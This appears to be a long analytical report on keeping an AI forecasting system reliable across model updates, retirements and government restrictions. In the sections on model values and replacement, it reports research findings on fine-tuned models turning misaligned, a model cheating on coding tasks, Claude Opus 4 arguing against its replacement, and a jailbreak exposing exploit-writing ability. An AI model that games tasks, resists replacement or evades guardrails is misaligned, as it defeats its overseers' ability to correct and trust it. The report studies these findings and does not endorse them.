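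An AI forecaster is easier to test than most old software. Before a migration, the operator can save the system's probabilities for thousands of questions, along with the evidence it received. The new version should give nearly the same probabilities from the same evidence, so the operator can test it even if nobody yet knows the right answers. Cheap AI labour would let the operator rehearse a migration several times and compare the results, which could move the success rate from the first row of the migration table towards the last.

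If AI does the maintenance, a single event, such as a provider's failure or a government order, could stop both the system and its repairs. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping a second coding model on its own machines and retaining engineers who understand the system. Coding agents also can't replace a burnt-out transformer or a failed cooling pump.

### What an institution needs instead

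A human forecasting office needs salaries, a building and usually a yearly budget vote. Its staff and building are easier to replace than advanced chips, because every country has people to train and offices to rent, while most advanced chips come from very few factories. An office also tends to fail gradually. If it loses a third of its staff, the rest can still answer the most important questions, whereas an AI model that loses part of its hardware may not run at all if the remaining memory is too small to hold it.

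Salaries are the largest expense, even for an AI system. Suppose ten analysts cost $180,000 each, or $1.8 million a year. A single-GPU system might need half of one engineer's time at the same rate, plus $8,000 for hardware and $900 for electricity, for a total of about $99,000 a year. At a 3% return after inflation, an endowment of $3.3 million could pay for the system indefinitely, while the analysts would need $60 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of data, but a system this cheap could be funded without depending on budget votes. The American intelligence prediction market had no such protection and closed when its funding ran out.

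People can sometimes keep working when funding stops. During the US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, many federal employees worked without pay because they expected to receive it later. Others had to stay at home, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never collected the household survey data needed for October's unemployment rate. A forecasting system with a prepaid cloud contract could have run throughout the shutdown, but it would have had no official unemployment rate for October.

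## What changes when models are updated or replaced

A provider can turn an AI system into a different one by changing the model behind it, even if the system still has power, money and working hardware. When people say a system has lasted, they may mean that its weights still exist, that a provider still offers a service under the same name, or that some AI system still does the same job, such as writing a ministry's forecasts. Any of these can end while the others continue.

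According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. Developers can use it until 14 January 2027. A forecasting office that then switches to a newer model will lose GPT-4o but will still use AI for the job.

### Measuring drift

To compare two versions of a system, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift as the share of requests on which the versions give different outcomes:

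D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here x is a typical request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are what the old and new versions do with it. In practice, an operator estimates D on a fixed set of test questions.

Two versions can be equally accurate and still differ a great deal. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If both get a question wrong, they must have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. With error rates e₁ and e₂, and a share w of questions that both get wrong,

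D = e₁ + e₂ − 2w

Suppose an office replaces a model that gets 10% of questions wrong with another that has the same error rate. If both models make exactly the same mistakes, drift, the share of answers that change, is zero. If they never miss the same question, drift is 20%, but an office that checked only accuracy would see no change.

Drift can also include new mistakes even when overall accuracy improves. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% and drift is 8%, the new version has corrected 6% of the answers and gotten wrong 2% that were previously right. Researchers call these new mistakes negative flips.

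Some apparent drift is only noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model. In one earlier study, two such sets differed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in another. Against a baseline of 7%, a measured drift of 8% is very weak evidence of a real change. Finding no drift doesn't prove there is none, because two versions that agree on all 300 test questions could still differ on about 1% of requests.

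Forecasts need a looser definition of "different", since 60% and 61% are practically the same answer. An office might count two forecasts as different only if they are more than ten percentage points apart.

A model's behaviour can also change with its settings. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested them for bad behaviour on other subjects. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An operator who tested such a model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could expose users to bad behaviour that the tests had missed. Kaplan caused the change in behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show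 how often ordinary updates have the same effect.

### Silent updates

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour without public disclosure. The weights may stay the same, since a new safety filter or new instructions can also change what users see.

In August 2026, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall 2026) scored nine providers on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8).

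| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes a map from general names to exact versions | 2 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it evaluated is the one it serves | 0 |

GPT-5 is an example of why nobody passes the last test. OpenAI's safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't link the two sets of names. Even if it did, customers would have to trust OpenAI about which model was answering them.

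A model's identifier can be tied more closely to an exact version. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do. Customers can record the hash and check it later, but they still have to trust Replicate to run the matching version.

Developers have been able to use DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but the model behind that name went through ten releases over 19 months. If a forecasting office had used "deepseek-chat" throughout, its accuracy record would combine results from several models. DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, so they weren't strictly silent updates, but they would still have surprised an office that never read the release notes.

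One person scored all nine providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so it is unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed. The scores also measure disclosure, so a provider that never changes its models could still score badly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often models changed at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve them. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Those probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged only unusually large jumps.

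There were 37 suspected changes to model endpoints in just over four months, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was at OpenAI, and 34 affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't stop a hosting company from changing how it runs the model. An office that wants the full stability of open weights has to keep its own copy and control the software around it.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, and none confirmed a specific one, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through one large gateway supply the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output and reports a trial on 131 endpoints.

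### Recorded changes in performance

Worry about drift became widespread in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe this drop as happening "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were openly different. The drop also had a lot to do with formatting, because the June version put extra markup around its code. A person could easily delete the markup, but a program couldn't run the code directly with it there.

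*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) provides a longer record, from materials science. It tested GPT models repeatedly over 18 months on the same task, predicting a material's bandgap from its chemical formula. The bandgap helps determine how well a material conducts electricity.

| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest departure from that average |
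|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The researchers trace the 43% to a change in OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024, which they call undocumented. But OpenAI lists a version of GPT-4o with that date in its name. If the researchers requested the model by its general name, requesting an earlier dated version might have avoided the jump. The smaller variations could come from updates or from chance differences between runs.

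A model may change even when its dated version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to judge other AI output. The researchers found a strong effect in May 2026, but none when they repeated the procedure in June. They conclude that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but all eight June runs gave exactly zero, which could also mean that something in the experiment had broken. OpenAI hasn't confirmed a change.

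### Retirement and stored weights

Providers announce most replacements in advance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes nearly identical stages of retirement at every major lab, but the terms differ. The table combines Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) with OpenAI's model retirement policy for developers. The service lives are estimates based on the dates in models' names.

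| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days | Six months for general models, three for specialised ones |
| Recent service lives | 12–25 months | 14–30 months |
| Access after retirement | Claude Opus 3 only | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Promise to keep weights | At least as long as the company exists | None in its retirement policy |

OpenAI doesn't always seem to give six months' notice before retiring a general model. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI gives no such reason for these two. Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model lose their version when the company shuts down the underlying model.

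In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of any future model it uses heavily inside the company. It retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its reasons for keeping the weights include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz said the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

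Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through this full process, on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models. It keeps their weights, but nobody outside the company can use them. Companies are also not very durable archives, since listed companies have a half-life of about ten years.

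In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made an unconditional promise to preserve model weights. A company might discover after release that a model is extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help people make biological weapons. Someone could then steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. One of his readers suggested keeping such a model offline for study and deleting it on a set date. A forecasting archive would lose little by allowing this exception, because most forecasting models would never need it.

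### Whether purpose carries over

If each model stays in service for about 18 months, about 67 models will fill a role that lasts a century. New models don't automatically share their predecessors' values, so developers have to train those values in again, using written statements of how a model should behave and examples of good behaviour.

Several studies that Kaplan cites show how easily later training can disturb such values. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless data can weaken its safety training. Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began answering unrelated questions in alarming ways, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the researchers presented it as being for educational use, which suggests that the apparent reason for a task affects what a model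 learns from it.

More safety training can repair such damage in one setting but leave it in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After further safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Values have also shifted between released versions. Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across versions of 14 models, and Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the model's name stayed the same. Kaplan points out that neither team reported the smallest change it could reliably detect.

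Whether a purpose survives many generations of models also depends on how developers pass it on. Suppose each model learned its purpose only from the model before it and kept 98% of it. After 67 generations, about 26% would remain. If developers instead trained every model on the original text, with the same 2% loss, each would keep 98%. In practice, developers use both methods, since they often have existing models write training examples or grade answers for new ones.

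The text can change too. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. These changes, on which customers have no vote, may well make the models better. But even if training passed on the new text perfectly, the models would have a slightly different purpose from their predecessors.

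A model might also resist being replaced. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its successor wouldn't share its values, and that it sometimes misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes preserving weights will reduce this risk. Haggstrom answers that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they shouldn't have released that system. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that newer models object to retirement much less than older ones did, but suspects they have adapted to it in an unhealthy way.

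### The cost of standing still

An office could avoid many of these problems by running one open-weight model forever, but it would miss later improvements. For example, an office that froze its system in mid-2025 would have missed the progress that has since brought forecasting bots almost level with professional forecasters.

A new model can't improve forecasts without changing some of them, so some drift is desirable. Abbas and colleagues treat drift as a way to find the cases that someone should inspect. If a new model moves 30 of an office's 200 open forecasts by more than ten points, an analyst can read the reasons for those 30 before the office adopts the model.

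### Pinning and regression tests

Version pinning lets customers decide when to change models. They request a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 instead of the general name gpt-5, which may later refer to a newer version. A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it, and pinning doesn't prevent faults elsewhere in the service. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the interface developers used had not changed.

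Regression tests are tasks that an operator repeats before and after a change to find anything that has stopped working. Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down what the system must do, testing each kind of risk separately, and blocking an update that fails any of these tests. Separate tests matter because an update can raise the average score while introducing a serious fault.

In one study, researchers ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code was fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required strictly formatted output often went wrong. One database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could also have been chance.

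Some tests of a forecasting model don't require knowing what happened. A model that gives a ceasefire a 30% chance by June should give it at least a 30% chance by December. Its forecast should move in the right direction when it receives a new report, and the model should detect if the report is a year old.

Testing accuracy takes longer. A newer model may have been trained on the outcomes of old questions, so the office has to wait for new ones to resolve. If it asks 100 questions a year, as ACE did, and they resolve at a steady rate, only about 16 will resolve during Anthropic's 60-day notice period. The office should therefore start testing a successor as soon as one appears. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, almost a year before the planned retirement of Opus 4.5, which was enough time for a proper comparison.

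The office should also store its tests on its own machines. OpenAI scheduled its hosted tool for evaluating models to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their tests elsewhere.

### Models compared with staff

Human institutions also replace their members, but few test new staff nearly as thoroughly as an office can test a new model. The office can give the model thousands of questions before it starts work, but could hardly ask that of a new analyst. It can also keep an old open-weight model and consult it years later.

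Staff at a forecasting office usually leave a few at a time, and those who stay can tell newcomers why the office distrusts a certain source or treats one government's statistics with caution. When an office relies on one model, replacing that model in effect replaces the whole forecasting staff in a day. The new model will have no record of the office's habits unless someone has written them down.

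An office can copy the gradual turnover of staff by averaging the answers of several models and replacing one model at a time. If it uses five and a new one differs from its predecessor by 20 percentage points on some question, the average moves by only four points. The office has time to find out which of the two was right. This works best with models from different providers, or with open-weight models the office runs itself, because a single provider may retire several models at once. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-5, o3 and several of their variants on 11 December 2026.

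## How governments can restrict, redirect or switch off AI reasoning

Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 12 June 2026, it switched off its two most capable models worldwide on the same day the US Commerce Department sent it a letter about them.

Governments can cut off access to a model, punish the company that provides it, or influence the model's answers. A forecasting office might lose its system, be barred from dealing with its supplier, or keep the system and get different answers without knowing why.

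### The June 2026 export order

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more guardrails and is for general use, while Mythos went to selected organisations. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either model, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it blocked everybody, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

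The government said it was worried about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its guardrails. Researchers had reportedly found a method that gave users the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of this risk. He also said that it hadn't gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said a private letter of this kind didn't need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models beforehand.

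The law firm Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In the letter, the department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to grant this power, which suggests that the department may not have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

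Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The security concern may have been real even if officials were also quicker to act against a company they disliked. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, but outsiders couldn't make that comparison because the Commerce Department didn't publish the letter or its reasons at the time.

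On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies. Fable was back worldwide by 1 July, after 19 days. An office that relied only on Fable would have had a working forecaster for about 95% of the year. With a tested substitute that took a day to switch on, the figure would have been 99.7%. The letter covered only two models, so even an older version of Claude could have been the substitute.

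The order still influenced companies after it ended. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future models before release. OpenAI had already agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. A June executive order describes such cooperation as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

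An earlier Italian case was much more limited. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy but kept it running elsewhere. The regulator published its reasons and its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI met enough of the conditions to restore the service after four weeks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

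American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its two restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused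 on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The agency that manages federal personnel blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Agencies with no part in the dispute, such as the nuclear safety regulator, also complied. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

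Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

The memo made several claims about the risk, and Anthropic answered them in court.

| Pentagon's concern | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | It can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it |
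| A new version could contain hidden changes | The Pentagon tests each version before using it |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operations | It only offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions |
| An executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Amodei had confirmed that the company didn't object to that use |

The government dropped the first concern during the case and then relied mainly on the second. It also conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

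On 26 March Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation before her. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude or move to another supplier. But Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review that one. On 8 April that court refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during a war.

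The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because the two laws define the risk differently.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Designation in force | No | Yes |

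Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law. Her evidence on motive is strong because Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The ban also went far beyond military systems. But she agreed that the Pentagon can choose its own AI supplier.

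The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

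The majority also rejected the argument that a deployed model is safe because nobody can change it. It reasoned that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Any long-lived AI system has this problem, because a frozen model goes out of date and updating it requires trust in whoever trains it. Testing can miss bad behaviour, as Kaplan's experiment showed. But these problems affect every provider, so they don't explain why only Anthropic should be excluded.

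Hegseth celebrated the September ruling with a post that began "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that his spokesman said the decision completely validated the Pentagon's position. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

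The Pentagon could still get AI reasoning from other suppliers, but it lost one that had warned it, on technical grounds, that its own product wasn't reliable enough for certain uses. A forecasting office needs its suppliers to be able to give such warnings without risking their other business.

### Pressure on what a model says

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules and didn't fix the problem, the supplier has to pay to remove the system. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions or test results, and don't have to hand over its weights.

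The order applies only to what the government buys, and a government is entitled to want accurate answers. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a factual error whatever one's politics. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheapest to adjust it for all customers.

China's rules go much further, because they cover services offered to the public. Since August 2023, providers have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers test for this by writing at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

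Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training on text that censors had already filtered. Even so, such a model would serve a forecasting office badly on questions such as whether China's leadership will change.

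Published weights make some of this reversible. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and released the result. But published weights also let people remove safety training or add their own bias.

Developers can change a model's answers with little work, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times later put a set of political survey questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions, and found that by 11 July its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right.

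Changing instructions can also go wrong. Earlier that week, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May. It began doing so after a change it called unauthorised had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

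No government ordered these changes, but an official with influence over an owner could use the same method without leaving a court record or export letter. The change could be small as well as quick. Suppose a model gave a 30% chance of recession whenever it would otherwise have given 40%, and recessions followed 40% of the time. An office would need about 170 of these forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from outcomes, which could take decades if it asked for only a few a year. Comparing the model with a saved earlier version would reveal the ten-point gap immediately, although the office would still have to find out which version was right.

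### Political pressure on human forecasters

Governments also pressure the people who produce inconvenient numbers. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the firing of Erika McEntarfer, the bureau's commissioner, and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

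McEntarfer was about a year and a half into a four-year term, but the law that set the term didn't stop the president from dismissing her early. The dismissal did not immediately change the figures, which career staff compile and the commissioner sees only when they are finished. Five weeks later, under an acting head, the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and a loss of 13,000 in June. It is encouraging that the bureau still published weak figures, but this can't show whether staff later became more cautious about which problems they investigated or how they described them.

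Argentina fared much worse. In early 2007 its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards, official inflation was less than half of what independent economists estimated, and in 2011 the government fined consultancies that published their own figures. A new government suspended the index at the end of 2015, and a rebuilt one appeared in June 2016, more than nine years after the interference began.

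Some institutions have stronger legal protection. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. When President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, she challenged him in court and was still in office when the Supreme Court heard her case in January 2026. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts, and the finance minister can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee.

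### Speed, visibility and reversal

| Case | Time to take effect | What outsiders could see | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Claude | Same day | The shutdown, but not the letter | 19 days |
| Pentagon and federal ban | Hours for some agencies, up to 180 days for the military | Nearly everything, because of the lawsuits | 27 days for the wider ban; one designation remains after nine months |
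| Grok's instructions | Overnight | The published text | Hours or days |
| Dismissal of the statistics chief | Same day | The dismissal and its stated reason | Staff continued; the dismissal stood |
| Argentina's price index | Months | A growing gap with private estimates | More than nine years |

A president can dismiss an official as quickly as a company can switch off a model, but switching off a model can stop more work. McEntarfer's dismissal removed one person and left the people who did the work, whereas the export order stopped all use of two models at once.

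A model is also easier to restore than an institution. Fable presumably returned with the same weights, and if someone has quietly changed a model's instructions, a saved copy of the originals is enough to undo the damage. A statistics office may never get back the experts who left, and Argentina had to rebuild its index and then persuade people to believe it.

Interference with human staff is easier to notice because they can resign, speak to journalists or testify. Some of the Argentine statisticians who lost their posts publicly challenged the new figures. A model can't do this, and although the engineers who change it could, far fewer people may know about the change than would know about a purge in a government office.

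### The case for democratic control

A forecasting system that no government could switch off would score well for durability, but it could be dangerous. If it began helping people attack power stations, or kept giving confident advice based on a false assumption, someone would have to be able to stop it. Elected governments have a better claim to that power than company owners, because voters can remove a government.

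Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In the week it switched off its models, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or refuse its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who has to ask a supplier for an exception during an operation has a real problem. But the Pentagon could have solved it by choosing another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do. The argument is a much better reason for ending the contract than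 for telling every other agency and contractor to shun the company.

The government also has good reason to act quickly, because a three-month review is useless if a jailbreak lets attackers write working exploits today. Even in an emergency, it could publish its reasons within days, limit the order to the dangerous capability, set an expiry date, and let an independent body check the technical claims. The June order was short, but it met none of these basic conditions when Commerce issued it. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right, but clear rules would also help users know which systems they can depend on.

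### What protects an AI forecaster

An office can prepare for all of these pressures, but no single precaution works against every one.

| Precaution | Against a loss of access | Against punishment of a provider | Against slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second provider in the same country | Works unless the order covers both | Works, though the second may become more compliant | Weak if both follow the same rules |
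| A provider in another country | Works unless the office's own government bans it | Works | Replaces one government's influence with another's |
| The office's own copy of published weights | Works while the office may legally run it | Works | Prevents new changes but keeps any existing bias |
| Legal protection | Slow unless a court acts urgently | Can reverse it, as in California | Useful if the law requires changes to be public |

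A second provider is the cheapest precaution and would have been enough in June 2026, but it wouldn't be enough if Commerce applied the same reasoning to every powerful American model. Mayer Brown warns that the precedent could expose any company whose AI can find software flaws to similar treatment.

Using models from several countries protects against any one government but creates other political risks. An office outside the United States that used only American models could lose them over a dispute it had no part in. If it used a Chinese model as a backup, it would have to check the answers for the biases that Pan and Xu measured. Its own government might also object. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025.

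The forecasting office is best protected against a sudden loss of access to a model if it runs published weights itself. A government can still forbid its own agencies to use those weights, so if the office is part of a ministry, its own minister may switch the model off.

Only law or politics can restrain that minister, and existing protections cover the companies more than the forecasts. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but it doesn't give any ministry a right to keep using Claude or any citizen a right to see what Claude would have predicted.

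A legislature could give an AI forecaster the kind of independence it gives a statistics office or a central bank. It could place the system in a public body whose head serves a fixed term and can be removed only for cause. The law could require the body to publish the model's instructions, announce and explain changes in advance, and release forecasts on fixed dates whether or not ministers like them. It could still let the government shut the system down in an emergency, but require it to justify the shutdown to a court or a parliamentary committee soon afterwards.

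This would make quiet interference much harder, but its strength would depend on the courts. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let the president remove members of two federal labour boards while they challenged their dismissals, although statutes allowed removal only for specific reasons. The court described the Federal Reserve as a special case. An AI forecasting body would need a similar exception, but the court based the Federal Reserve's on the central bank's unusual structure and history, which a new agency would not have.
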